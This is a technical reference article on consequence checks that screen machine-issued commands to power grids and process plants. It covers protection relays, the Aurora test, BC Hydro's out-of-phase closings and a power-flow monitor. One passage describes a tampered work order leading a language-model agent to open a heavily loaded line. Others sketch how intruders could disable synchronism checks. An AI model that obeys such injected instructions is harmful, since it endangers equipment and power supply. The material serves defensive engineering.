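# Physical-consequence checks on machine-issued commands to power grids and other critical infrastructure

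## Commands, fixed protection and consequence checks

A consequence check predicts the physical result of a command to a power grid, pipeline or process plant before the equipment receives it, then releases, alters or refuses the command accordingly. Engineers have long had other safeguards, such as relays that disconnect a line when its current runs too high, rules that forbid certain switching operations, and shutdown systems that stop a process when a pressure passes its limit. Most of these act on fixed rules. A consequence check instead uses the system's present condition to compute how a particular command would change it.

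Some of the research began with the worry that intruders might use a cyber attack to send commands that look valid. Interest has widened because machine-learning software now proposes commands too. The subject therefore draws on power engineering, computer security and machine learning, and more recently on law, since legislators have begun to regulate AI in critical infrastructure.

### From control room to equipment

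The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how an order to open a circuit breaker usually reaches a distant substation. An operator selects the breaker on a screen in the control centre, and a control server sends a message to the substation by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. At the substation, a remote terminal unit, a small computer that controls the local equipment, receives the message and operates the breaker. Engineers call the server, links and field devices together SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. When the breaker opens, current stops flowing through that line and the rest of the network has to carry it. The operator's screen shows the result after the server next polls the substation, which happens every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples.

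In a refinery or waterworks, the command is more often a setpoint, a target value such as a tank level. A supervisory controller sends the setpoint to a programmable logic controller beside the process, which adjusts a valve until the measured level matches the target. If the setpoint is bad, the local controller causes harm while working correctly.

Some field devices, such as protective relays, also run their own programs and can operate a breaker without a command from the control room, so a check there does not cover those operations. Devices along the ordinary command route can verify that a message has the right format, comes from a permitted source and names a breaker that exists, but no step on that route calculates where the current will go once the breaker opens.

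### Learned controllers and well-formed commands

A learned controller is trained on data or in simulation to choose commands. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward for each result, and becomes more likely to choose actions that earned high rewards. A language-model agent is a text-generating model that can use software tools. It reads a request along with alarms and documents, then produces a structured call to one of the tools. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists jobs that such an agent might do for a grid operator, including summarising alarms, working out new generator outputs and preparing a switching request.

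Each tool has a schema, which specifies the fields and value ranges that a call must satisfy. Passing this check shows only that the call is correctly formed. In Rafy's example, a tampered work order leads an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The call satisfies the schema but can cut off part of the network or push another line past its rating. An agent can make the same error without an attacker, because predicting text is not the same as solving a grid's equations. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, states formally the general point that a model's giving an action high probability does not imply that anyone should authorise it in the present physical state.

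Lin, Slagell and colleagues, in *Semantic Security Analysis of SCADA Networks to Detect Malicious Control Commands* (2013), pointed out that a harmful command usually travels in a legitimate format and causes no unusual network traffic, so a detector that looks only at the network has little evidence to use. Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, tested a related problem on two simulated distribution networks with solar panels and batteries, which are distributed energy resources (DER). A lookup of familiar senders and values refused none of the hostile commands in four scenarios where the attacker used a valid credential and everyday values. A second check compared each command with what operators had done at similar voltages, prices and sunlight. It refused 91.7% of the hostile commands in one of those scenarios but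 only 3.9% in another, where the attacker cut solar output when the market was paying for it.

That second test measures how far a command departs from operators' habits, whereas a consequence check compares the command's effects with written limits to protect equipment and supply. Cutting solar output at the wrong price may break no physical limit, in which case, as Blakely notes, a check on physical safety has no basis for blocking it.

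### The layers already in place

Fixed protection here means relays, trips and safety systems that act when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, whoever or whatever caused it. On a grid, the central device is the protective relay. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes how it works. When lightning or an equipment failure causes a short circuit, the relay senses the abnormal voltage and current and signals a breaker to disconnect the affected element. According to *Power Systems Protection*, an overview from the electrical engineers' association IEEE, the whole operation can take as little as one to three cycles of the power frequency, which is roughly 17 to 60 milliseconds.

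NERC divides a relay's reliability into dependability (it operates when it should) and security (it does not operate when it should not). Engineers coordinate relay settings so that a fault takes as little equipment as possible out of service. They also set relays to tolerate heavy loading, including temporary extremes from which the system can recover. Relays are therefore designed not to operate under some of the stressed conditions that a bad command can produce.

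An interlock is a preset rule that forbids a command unless stated conditions hold, such as "do not open this disconnector under load" (a disconnector is a switch that cannot safely interrupt current). Connecting a generator to the grid calls for a similar but more elaborate check, because the connection is safe only when the generator's voltage closely matches the grid's in size, frequency and phase (the position in the alternating cycle). The IEEE's *Tutorial on the Protection of Synchronous Generators* (2011) describes the synchronism-check relay, which permits or blocks an operator's attempt to close the breaker but does not adjust the machine. An automatic synchroniser also measures how fast the phase difference is changing and sends the closing signal early to allow for the time the breaker takes to close. This is a prediction, though only about one machine and one breaker, so the boundary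 between interlocks and consequence checks is less sharp in practice than in theory.

Process plants have safety instrumented systems, which bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a predetermined threshold. Each combines sensors, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve. NIST reports that these systems are often independent of the ordinary control system, so that its failure does not disable them, although some newer designs let the two communicate.

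The remaining layer is a calculation called contingency analysis. Software takes an estimate of the grid's current state, removes one line, transformer or generator, calculates the new flows and checks for overloads, then repeats this for the next element. It usually uses a power flow calculation, which finds steady voltages and line flows from the network's topology, generation and load. The DC version is a faster linear approximation that covers active power only. Contingency analysis is based on the N-1 rule, under which the loss of any single element must not endanger the system.

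Contingency analysis is the existing method most similar to a consequence check, since both predict from the grid's present state. But contingency analysis works through a list of possible failures, while a consequence check tests the command that someone is about to send. Lin and colleagues describe two further practical limits of contingency analysis. Time constraints confine the list to low-order failures, mostly one element at a time, while a single network message can operate several breakers. Control centres also typically refresh their estimate of the grid's state at intervals on the order of minutes.

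A grid can also satisfy the N-1 rule and still fail. *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by UCTE, the association that then coordinated continental Europe's grid operators, found that the system met the rule just before Italy lost power, but only on the assumption that operators would use a remedy outside Switzerland, chiefly shutting down storage pumps in Italy. At 03:01 a Swiss line tripped after a flashover to a tree. An automatic device then blocked its reconnection because the phase angle between its two ends had grown too large. A neighbouring line could carry the extra load for about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know this limit. They asked Italy for a smaller cut in imports than was needed, and at 03:25 the neighbouring line also flashed over, probably because heat had made it sag. Italy separated from the European network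 about 12 seconds later. UCTE recommended including phase angle and voltage stability in routine contingency analysis.

### Protection and checks compared

| | Fixed protection | Consequence check |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of action | After a measured quantity crosses a limit | Before the command goes out |
| Information | Measurements at or near the equipment | A model of the wider system |
| Basis of decision | A fixed threshold | A prediction that changes with the system's state |
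| Assurance | Certified equipment that responds in milliseconds | A computation that can be late or wrong |
| Trigger | The physical condition, whatever its cause | A command on the path where the check sits |

Checking a command before it is carried out matters most where a relay would act too late. An IEEE tutorial discusses the accidental connection of a generator that is standing still. Current from the grid heats the surface of the rotor and can damage the machine within seconds. Some of the relays that might detect this are out of service, because utilities often disable a generator's protection while it is offline, and others trip too slowly. The tutorial recommends a dedicated relay scheme. That is the right answer, because a check on the command would remove only one cause of the accident. Current can also jump across an open breaker when nobody has sent a command.

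A relay at one end of a line cannot measure the overload that opening the line would cause two substations away. A consequence check can predict that overload, but only from a network model, a stored description of the grid's topology, ratings and current measurements that some papers call a digital twin. An error in any of these carries over into the check's result.

Simple checks can run quickly. Rafy's prototype answered within 0.44 milliseconds in 95% of trials on an ordinary computer, but it was solving linear equations for a test network with 14 nodes. A large grid or a more detailed simulation needs far more computation. Designers must also decide what happens when the answer does not arrive. The policy engine in Blakely's test network denies a command if the context check fails or responds late. This "fail-closed" rule reduces the risk of letting a harmful command through (an unsafe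 release) but raises the risk of refusing a harmless or necessary one (a false block).

Checks on commands face the same trade-off between dependability and security as protective relays. Blocking a legitimate command can do damage, because an order to disconnect some customers may be what keeps the rest supplied. Blakely's context check refused 1.28% of legitimate commands, and he doubts that even a 1% allowance for such refusals could be deployed unchanged on a busy network.

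A consequence check cannot replace protection, for the reason given in the last row of the table. Fraunhofer's *Protection System* reproduces the North American definition, under which relays "respond to electrical quantities". A relay therefore trips in the same way for a lightning strike, an operator's slip or a learned controller's mistake. A consequence check examines only commands sent through it, so it cannot act when a tree touches a line or when a command reaches the breaker by another route. It may also release a harmful command because its model is wrong. IEEE warns that operating procedures are no substitute for automatic protection of a generator, and the same reasoning applies to software that screens commands.

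The check is still useful on a grid with protective relays, because a relay saves equipment by disconnecting it, which shifts its load onto the equipment that remains. In 2003, automatic trips of the remaining cross-border lines disconnected Italy from the rest of the European grid. A check that prevents the first overload avoids both the equipment damage and the need to disconnect.

### The release rule

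In its simplest form a consequence check applies one condition. Write $x$ for the present state of the system, $a$ for the proposed command and $f(x,a)$ for the state that the model predicts will follow. Then

$$\text{release } a \text{ in state } x \text{ only if } f(x,a)\in S .$$

$S$ is the safe set, the collection of states that the check's author has declared acceptable. Rafy defines it for a grid by four requirements: the network stays connected and its equations have a solution, every line flow stays within the line's rating, every generator stays within its output limits, and the amount of load that the operator disconnects stays within a budget. The prediction comes from a DC power flow,

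$$p = A^{\mathsf T}BA\,\theta, \qquad F = BA\,\theta ,$$

where $p$ is the net power that enters the network at each node, $\theta$ the phase angle at each node and $F$ the flow on each line. The matrix $A$ records which nodes each line joins, and the diagonal matrix $B$ how readily each line carries power. To test an order to open a line, the check removes that line from the matrices, solves the left-hand equation for the angles, computes the flows from the right-hand one and compares them with the ratings.

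Whether a command is safe can depend on the state of the grid when it is issued. Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, are the only link between a power station and a town. In the evening each line carries 60 MW, so opening one would put 120 MW on the other, and the check blocks the command. At night each carries 40 MW, so the same command, from the same operator and in the same format, would put 80 MW on the remaining line, and the check allows it.

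Rafy proves that no command released under this rule takes the system outside $S$, given three assumptions. Every command must pass through the check, the equipment must execute only released commands, and the model must predict exactly the quantities that define $S$. The proof is only a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from these assumptions. The first two depend on access control and wiring, but the third never holds exactly.

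How far from true it can be before the check suffers is something Rafy tested by introducing model mismatch, a difference between the network model and the real system. With load measurements wrong by up to 20% in either direction, the check accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. With true line ratings 20% below those in the model, it accepted 30.09%. Errors in load partly cancel across the network, whereas overstated ratings all err towards release. The ratings were synthetic and the network tiny, so the percentages will not carry over to a real grid, but the lesson about ratings probably does. Or describes a more cautious rule for such cases. Let $U$ be the set of states that the real system might be in, given the doubt about the measurements. Applied to the release rule, the idea becomes

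$$\text{release } a \text{ only if } f(x',a)\in S \text{ for every } x'\in U .$$

As the doubt grows, so does $U$, and the check refuses more commands, including good ones.

The formula also leaves out time. A power flow describes the grid after it has settled. As the grid moves from one settled state to the next, the generators swing against each other, and voltages or currents may go outside their limits even if the final state is acceptable. A time-domain simulation computes that movement, but it requires more computing and more data about the generators. While the check runs, the grid's real state may also drift from the snapshot being checked.

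History drops out because $x$ usually lists present flows and voltages. Two lines that carry the same current look identical in such a list even if one of them has been overloaded for ten minutes and is hot. An author can add conductor temperature or tank level to $x$, and must then model how these change. The formula above also describes a one-step check: it looks only at the state immediately after a single command, and a state can lie inside $S$ while every available next move leads out of it. Control theory has a stronger condition, the control barrier function, which Or reviews. It uses a function $h$ that is zero or positive throughout the safe set and requires

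$$\dot h(x,a)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0 ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $a$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. Well inside the set $h$ may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge not at all. The method still needs a trustworthy estimate of the state, and the condition by itself cannot establish that the estimate is one.

The release rule also does not determine what happens after a refusal. Rafy's prototype takes no action, lists the limits that the command would have broken and refers the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. Taking no action can be the wrong choice when a line on the grid is already overheating. A shield, a check that researchers place between a learned controller and its environment, instead replaces the unsafe action with a safe one.

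### How ordinary commands add up to damage

Individually ordinary commands can cause damage in at least three ways. The grouping is specific to this reference, and real events often involve more than one of these ways.

**Some commands are harmful only when badly timed relative to the system's motion.** Closing a breaker between a generator and the grid is routine when their voltages are in step, but it can violently twist the generator's shaft when they are not, as a 2007 generator test demonstrated. A DC power flow calculation cannot distinguish the two cases because it models only the settled state afterwards, which may be the same in both.

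A sequence of commands can put a grid in a state from which it can't safely return, even though each command may pass a one-step check. For example, when an operator opens a line, power takes other routes, and the phase angle between the line's ends can grow too wide for the line to be safely reconnected. Catching this problem requires a calculation that looks several commands ahead or tests whether a safe return remains possible.

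**Heat, wear or fluid can accumulate** over repeated commands. A pump command that adds a little water to a tank is harmless until the tank is full. Sensors can measure level and temperature, but metal fatigue is harder to measure. IEEE warns that switching near a power station can set up twisting oscillations in a turbine shaft and use up much of its fatigue life in one or a few severe incidents. The damage remains after the current returns to normal.

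## The Aurora generator test and out-of-phase breaker closing

In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing a circuit breaker. They ran the test, named Aurora, for the Department of Homeland Security. Seven years later the department released 840 pages about it in response to a request for files on an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name. Waltman reported in *Aurora* that the generator weighed 27 tons and that the test took almost a year to plan, cost over two million dollars and lasted three minutes.

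The laboratory wanted to show that someone could use a grid's own equipment to cause physical damage. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer who later worked on countermeasures, wrote in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that earlier hacking demonstrations had not persuaded industry executives to act. The laboratory's engineers therefore disconnected the generator from the grid, let it drift out of step and reconnected it, then repeated the sequence.

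Zeller's *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (2011) describes the video that CNN broadcast that September. The machine jolts visibly and throws off small pieces of the coupling that joins engine to generator. After more than a dozen jolts, white smoke fills the room. The measured torque reportedly reached up to five times normal. Both machines were damaged, and the engine was scrapped. In Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), Weiss reported damage to 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and the loss of the coupling. Instruments on the surrounding grid recorded no noticeable effect.

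### What is disputed about the test

Some of the press coverage was wrong. Schneier on Security's *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct* (2007) reproduces the Associated Press report, which described an "industrial turbine spinning wildly out of control" until the power shut down. The machine was a diesel generator, and a series of jolts on reconnection to the grid broke it. A later article in *Wired* attributed the damage to 30 lines of code. Weiss replied that the test involved no malicious software, only existing relay settings and a laptop that sent breaker commands.

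Protection engineers had a more serious complaint, that the test lacked safeguards. Zeller, who worked for the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, wrote that the set-up had no vibration limit switches, no overspeed limit on the engine, and no working synchronism check, which blocks a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step. The relay had this function, he wrote, but the test team disabled it as part of the simulated intrusion. He added that a real intruder would have had to get past several passwords and an alarm to the control room, which the test team treated as trivial.

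Weiss and three others denied this in Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* (2013), writing that relay experts had planned the test with no such equipment disabled. In another post for Control Global, Weiss added that independent consultants had configured the protection to industry standards and that both the synchronism check and the vibration sensors were on.

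These accounts contradict each other, and both come from people with a stake in the answer. Zeller's employer sold relays that already contained the function he recommended, while the *Power Magazine* contributors were promoting or installing additional devices. The two sides may partly be discussing different breakers, since a working check at the generator's own breaker does not prevent another breaker from closing out of phase. But Zeller placed the disabled function at the breaker that tied the generator to the grid, so this cannot explain the whole disagreement. If Zeller is right, the test shows what happens after an intruder has defeated the main safeguard, whereas if Weiss is right, ordinary protection was inadequate even when it was working. Both sides accept that closing a breaker out of phase can destroy a machine, which power engineers knew long before 2007.

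### Why the timing matters

Both commands in the Aurora sequence were routine, but the timing of the second caused the harm. A generator on a grid turns in step with all the others. When a breaker disconnects it, the engine or turbine keeps driving the shaft but the grid no longer takes the power, so the generator speeds up and its voltage moves ahead of the grid's in phase. If the generator still supplies a local load about equal to its output, the drift is slow and may be hard to detect.

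Closing the breaker joins two voltages that no longer match. A large current flows, and the magnetic forces inside the generator pull the rotor back into line with the grid. Since the grid is far heavier than any one machine, the generator's shaft takes most of the jerk. Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, a study of two accidents at a Canadian utility, estimated the peak torque as

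$$T \approx \frac{V^2}{X}\left(\sin\delta + 2\sin\frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

where $T$ is in multiples of the machine's rated torque, $V$ is the voltage (1 when normal), $\delta$ is the phase difference when the contacts meet, and $X$ is the total reactance, the opposition that the generator, its transformer and the grid offer to alternating current. For the generator in their study $X$ was about 0.375. A closing at 10 degrees, the most that the IEEE's standards treat as reasonable, gives 0.93 times rated torque. A closing at 180 degrees gives about 5.3 times. The formula peaks at 120 degrees, although the current is largest at 180.

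Manufacturers must build generators to survive a short circuit at their terminals, but closing a breaker out of phase can be worse. In *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, found that the worst such closing produces more torque than the short circuit unless the reactance outside the generator is at least 1.6 times the generator's own. A strong grid connection is usually an advantage, but its low reactance makes this accident more severe. EPRI was reluctant to say how much torque breaks a given machine, partly because every earlier fault and switching operation has already used up some of the shaft's fatigue life.

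### The synchronism-check relay and its gaps

The standard defence is the synchronism-check relay. Its contact sits in series with the breaker's closing circuit, so a close command has no effect unless the voltages on the two sides of the breaker match within tolerance. EPRI called it the most effective protection against out-of-phase reclosing and gave 10 to 20 degrees as an acceptable phase difference.

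In a modern digital relay the check is a setting, and an intruder who can change settings can turn it off. Rod Hughes Consulting pointed out that older electromechanical relays had no communications link, so nobody could adjust or override them from outside the substation. EPRI suggested an electromechanical check for the same reason, though it cautioned that a person with access to the wiring could still defeat it.

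The relay's location is a bigger problem. If a generator and some nearby customers separate from the grid at a breaker several kilometres away, the generator's own breaker stays closed. The voltages on its two sides drift together, so the relay there measures no difference. Closing the distant breaker can then produce the same torque as closing the generator's own, because the same reactance lies between the machine and the grid. Zeller advised putting a synchronism check at every point where two parts of the system can be joined, and wiring the manual switches through it as well.

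### One wiring error at BC Hydro

The relay also relies on correct measurements. In December 2021 BC Hydro was returning a 526 MVA hydroelectric generator to service after replacing its transformer and control panels. The crew normally connected the generator through a 16 kV breaker beside it, but they also had to test the backup method, which used a 500 kV breaker. An installer had wired a small auxiliary voltage transformer in the backup circuit backwards. He had followed the layout on the drawing instead of the terminal labels, which were hard to see at the bottom of the panel.

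The reversed connection inverted the reference voltage, so two voltages in exact opposition appeared to match. The automatic synchroniser, the synchroscope (a dial that shows the operator the phase difference) and the synchronism-check relay all used this signal. On 3 December the synchroniser closed the breaker, with the check relay's permission, about 180 degrees out of phase. Another generator at the plant tripped. The crew found a configuration error in that generator's governor, the device that controls its speed, and took this to be the cause. They thought their own machine had merely closed at a poor angle.

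Four days later the crew synchronised by hand to be gentler on the neighbouring machines. The operator closed the breaker when the synchroscope showed a perfect match, which meant the true phase difference was exactly 180 degrees. Current peaked at 232 kA on a machine rated at 19 kA. Several protection functions began to respond, but none tripped the generator, and the crew went on with a 30-hour heating test of the transformer. They became suspicious only afterwards, when they saw that the recorded disturbance was far larger than a perfect closing should have caused.

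Nagpal and colleagues concluded that every protection function had behaved as designed, because none was in place to detect this condition. BC Hydro had used a dedicated scheme for out-of-phase closings for at least 20 years, but it covered only the 16 kV breaker. The utility ruled out adding a trip at the 500 kV breaker as unsafe. A breaker interrupts alternating current as the current passes through zero, and an out-of-phase closing can delay those zero crossings. Several of the utility's newer 500 kV breakers had failed during attempts to interrupt such currents.

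A routine test should have found the wiring error before the first closing. The worker did not record the voltage on the transformer's output side. Whoever prepared the electronic report had started from the previous unit's report, so that unit's perfect values appeared in place of the missing ones, and the report passed review.

Inspectors found no damage they could attribute to the closings, although they could not measure how much the closings had shortened the shaft's life. Nagpal and colleagues knew of a worse case, in which an out-of-phase closing damaged the rotor of an 800 MVA steam generator, kept the unit out of service for 98 days and cost about 16 million dollars. They recommended separate voltage transformers and circuits for the synchroniser and the check relay. They also suggested testing the wiring after any change by first connecting the generator through a system already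 known to work. The voltages on the two sides of the other breaker must then be in phase, so an inverted signal shows up at once.

BC Hydro's case is stronger evidence than the Aurora video for anyone designing a check. The utility had fault recordings from a working plant and traced the error to particular terminals, and nobody had disabled the protection.

### A permission that expires before contact

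A correctly wired check can still fail if the breaker is slow. The contacts take time to meet after the close signal, and the phase difference keeps changing in the meantime. If the frequency difference, or slip, stays constant, then

$$\text{angle gained} = 360^\circ \times \text{slip frequency} \times \text{time}.$$

Suppose a generator is running 0.5 Hz faster than the grid, and its synchroniser has timed its signal for the breaker contacts to meet at zero degrees. If the breaker closes 0.1 seconds late, the generator gains $360 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 18$ degrees on the grid. The relay's permission was valid when it was given, but the angle at contact is outside the 10-degree guideline. For the BC Hydro machine, the torque formula gives about 1.7 times rated torque. At a slip of 0.05 Hz, the same delay adds only 1.8 degrees, which is why operators bring the two frequencies close together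 before closing the breaker.

Real delays can be much longer. Gross, Anderson and Young (1997), in *Avoid Generator and System Damage Due to a Slow Synchronizing Breaker*, described a July 1992 accident at the Pleasant Prairie power station in Wisconsin. A valve in the breaker mechanism stuck after a period of disuse. The breaker probably took about three seconds to close, by which time the 580 MW generator was more than 90 degrees ahead of the grid. Vibration tripped its turbine in less than two seconds, and the power swings also tripped the neighbouring unit. The utility found no damage but put the cost at about $270,000, mostly for replacement power. Gross and colleagues thought the shaft had almost certainly lost some of its life, citing an earlier analysis in which a single worst-case closing used up as much as 5% of a turbine-generator's life. Industry trouble reports from the previous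 decade contained at least 15 other cases of delayed closing, some at plants with check relays.

A close command cannot be cancelled once the breaker's mechanism has started, because reversing a half-closed breaker could make it fail violently. Gross and colleagues therefore designed a scheme that keeps measuring the angle after the command is sent. If the angle approaches a damaging value before the contacts meet, the scheme opens the adjacent breakers, so the slow breaker closes onto a dead section of the network. In one set of simulations, they assumed damage beyond 30 degrees and had the scheme act at 22 degrees, which left time for the adjacent breakers to open.

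They then tried it on a 5 kVA laboratory generator with a deliberately slowed breaker. The scheme cleared the connection before contact and avoided the surge. At a working power station, they connected it only as a monitor and recorded 14 closings, all at normal speed. The scheme raised no false alarms, but these closings cannot show how it would perform on a faulty one at full scale.

### Remedies and nuisance trips

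A delay is one of the cheapest remedies for deliberate or mistaken reclosing. A timer in the closing circuit gives the generator's protection time to detect the separation and take the machine off line. Every breaker that can separate the generator from the grid needs a timer, since a timer on one breaker does not delay the others. The delay also interferes with automatic reclosing, which utilities use to restore a line quickly after a lightning strike. Zeller would exempt automatic reclosing from the delay, except on breakers that can act as the tie between the generator and the grid.

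Zeller also proposed a second relay to supervise the first. It would have no communications link and a different password, and would be installed somewhere with different physical security, so an intruder who had taken over the main relay could not use the same route to the backup.

Other remedies try to detect the separation and trip the generator before anyone can reclose. A device at the generator can look for a sudden jump in the angle of its voltage or an unusually fast change in frequency. Wide-area schemes compare time-stamped angle measurements from the generator and other parts of the grid. These can detect even a slow drift, but they need a fast and reliable communications network. EPRI rated the methods as follows:

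| Method of detecting separation | Avoids needless trips | Operates when needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in voltage angle | Low | High | Low |
| Rate of frequency change | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fixed frequency limit | Medium | Low | Low |
| Frequency change plus estimated angle | High | Medium | Medium |
| Wide-area angle measurement | High | High | High |

These are an investigator's judgements, not failure rates from service. Overall, EPRI thought that no function at the generator would work every time.

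Owners cannot simply tighten the limits on their existing relays, because a sudden change in load also makes the frequency move and the voltage angle jump. A relay sensitive enough to catch every separation would trip on some of these ordinary events, and the grid would lose a healthy generator just when it was under strain. A NERC standard therefore requires owners to set frequency and voltage relays so that generators stay connected through such disturbances.

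Weiss accepted this objection and concluded that utilities needed purpose-built devices, which *Power Magazine* priced at less than a few thousand dollars each. Zeller argued instead that any extra device able to trip a generator might do so by mistake, because of a bad setting or a maintenance error, and that existing relays together with good security practice would usually be enough. Operating experience could have settled the argument, but in 2013 only two utilities were installing the devices, partly to show that they would not harm reliability. *Power Magazine* gave no count of needless trips. NERC issued a recommendation in 2010 and required progress reports every six months, but the recommendation did not have the force of a standard.

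### What a predictive check could add

At the moment of closing, a consequence check in the control centre is of little use, and a fixed relay at the breaker is better. With a slip of 0.5 Hz, the phase difference goes through a full circle every two seconds, so a control centre that polls its substations every five seconds, one of NIST's examples, cannot determine the angle when the contacts will meet. The relay measures both sides continuously, works when communications fail, and can block a hand-operated switch as well as a remote command.

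Prediction would be more useful one command earlier, when someone asks to open a breaker. A search through the connections in a network model can show whether the opening would leave a generator with no path to the main grid, and it needs no fast measurements. If so, the check could prompt for confirmation and then hold any close command that would rejoin the two parts until a local device confirmed that they were in step. This would help most where a breaker has no synchronism check of its own, or where several breakers together cut the generator off. Neither EPRI nor Zeller tested such a check, but Zeller proposed a simpler fixed version in which the relay counts the close commands it receives within a set period and delays or reports them.

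At BC Hydro, a predictive check using the same auxiliary transformer would have approved both closings. It would have needed an independent voltage measurement to prevent the first. Comparing the expected current with the recorded one would have been enough to prevent the second, and Nagpal and colleagues proposed a way to do this without a network model. Their scheme looks for a large, sudden current in a generator that was carrying no load just before. It detected the fault when tested on the recording of the second closing.

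No check on the command could have found the sticking valve at Pleasant Prairie, because the command was correct and the angle was acceptable when the signal went out. The remedy that Gross and colleagues designed depends on measurements that continue after the command is released, and a check that ends at approval does not make them.

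## Power-flow screening of remote commands at the University of Illinois

Hui Lin, Adam Slagell, Zbigniew Kalbarczyk, Peter Sauer and Ravishankar Iyer, at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, designed a monitor that reads switching commands as they cross the control network and calculates how power would flow if they were carried out. Lin and colleagues first tried it on small test grids for their 2013 workshop paper. In *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (2016, in print January 2018), Lin, Slagell and colleagues sped up the calculation, tested it on a model of the Polish grid and proposed a way to undo a bad command.

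They had intruders in mind, but the calculation takes no account of who sent the command.

### Several openings at once

Contingency analysis cannot cover this case in advance because there are too many combinations of line outages. One standard test grid has 30 nodes, which engineers call buses, and 41 lines, so there are 10,660 ways to lose three lines together. The Polish model has 2,736 buses, more than 3,300 lines and about six billion sets of three lines. The team eventually reached a speed of 0.2 seconds per set on an ordinary quad-core computer, but checking them all would still take nearly 40 years, and the loading of a grid changes by the hour.

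Control centres examine some multiple failures, but they rank them with a fast DC power flow and study only the worst few in detail. This is reasonable for accidents, because three unrelated lines seldom fail together. But an intruder can choose which lines open together, and may choose a less destructive combination to avoid notice.

A check that runs only when a command appears has just one combination to test. The workshop paper's simulated day contained about 900 breaker commands and 1,800 changes to settings. Checking them all at 0.2 seconds each would take nine minutes of computing.

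Lin and colleagues call a grid insecure if at least one line exceeds its power limit. In the Polish model, opening ten lines at random seldom made the grid insecure, but opening three heavily loaded lines did so in more than 90% of trials. The 30-bus grid had more spare capacity, with 29 of its 41 lines below 30% of their limits, and reaching the same rate required opening six heavily loaded lines.

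A grid that is insecure in this sense has not necessarily blacked out, because lines can carry some overload for a time, as one did in Switzerland in 2003. The workshop paper followed one severe case further. Three openings, combined with higher generation and demand, pushed nine more lines outside their limits. When the authors opened those nine as well, the power-flow calculation reached no solution, which they took to mean a blackout.

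### From packet to verdict

The monitor builds on Bro, an open-source program for inspecting network traffic. The team added a parser for DNP3, a protocol that many grid operators use for messages to substations. Read requests, about 77,000 of them in the simulated day, change nothing on the grid, so the monitor runs no power-flow calculation for them. For messages that write settings or operate devices, it extracts the target devices and the commands, then runs the calculation. Bro handled about 11,000 packets a second, and the power-flow calculation took almost a thousand times as long as the parsing.

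Next, the monitor needs the present state of the grid. It runs in the control centre and uses the voltage and power measurements already there, because fetching new ones from the substations would take time. A second monitor in each substation reads the sensors directly and observes the commands that reach the equipment. The two monitors compare their copies of the measurements and commands over an encrypted link. The copies will differ if someone altered a measurement on its way to the control centre or a command on its way out. This comparison runs at the same time as the power-flow calculation, so the screening result can come out before the monitors have finished verifying the inputs.

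The authors assume that an intruder may be inside the control-centre network and may have taken over the substation computers that pass on data and commands. They trust the sensors and the monitors, but little else. They trust the sensors because they think it is hard to physically tamper with many of them at many sites.

The third step is the calculation. For each bus $i$, the power that enters from generators, less what customers draw, must equal what flows out along the lines:

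$$P_i=\sum_k V_iV_k\left(G_{ik}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_k)+B_{ik}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_k)\right).$$

Here $P_i$ is the net active power at bus $i$, $V$ is the magnitude of each voltage and $\theta$ is its phase angle. $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ describe how readily the line between buses $i$ and $k$ conducts. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, the part that flows back and forth without doing net work. The check then works as in the DC version but also solves for voltage magnitudes.

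It then compares those flows with the limits and treats the command as malicious if even one line is overloaded. The workshop version also tested how far the voltage fell along each line. The later version uses only power limits, so it would pass a command that left voltages too low without overloading any line.

### Fewer rounds of calculation

The sines and cosines rule out a direct solution, so the standard Newton-Raphson method guesses the state, measures how badly the equations fail to balance, and corrects the guess using the slope of the equations at that point. A single line shows how this works. Suppose it carries power equal to $2\sin\theta$ and must deliver 1 unit, so the right angle is 30 degrees. The method starts from zero:

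| Round | Angle after correction | Remaining imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.65° | 0.041 |
| 2 | 29.99° | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 30.00° | below 0.000001 |

The DC approximation replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ and so stops at the first row. A user who can accept an imbalance of 0.001 can stop at the second. On a real grid, each round requires solving thousands of equations together, so saving even one round noticeably reduces computing time.

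Lin and colleagues reduced the number of rounds in three ways. Their version starts from the last known state of the grid instead of the usual guess (every voltage 1, every angle 0). It accepts an imbalance of one thousandth of a unit instead of the full method's one millionth, since the line limits are no more precise than that. It also fixes the number of rounds beforehand. For each line, they ran the full calculation with only that line out of service and recorded how many rounds it took. When a command opens several lines, the check uses the average of their recorded numbers, so if three lines needed 3, 4 and 5 rounds, the check runs 4.

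The averaging rule is empirical. It worked because the recorded numbers varied little, but several openings together may not settle as fast as each does alone.

The full method took up to ten iterations on these grids, or fifty when it failed to converge, while the shortened one took two to four. The shortened method cut the time on the Polish model from about 600 milliseconds to less than 200. It halved the time on the 24-bus and 39-bus grids but saved only 16% on the 30-bus grid, where the full method had needed three iterations on average.

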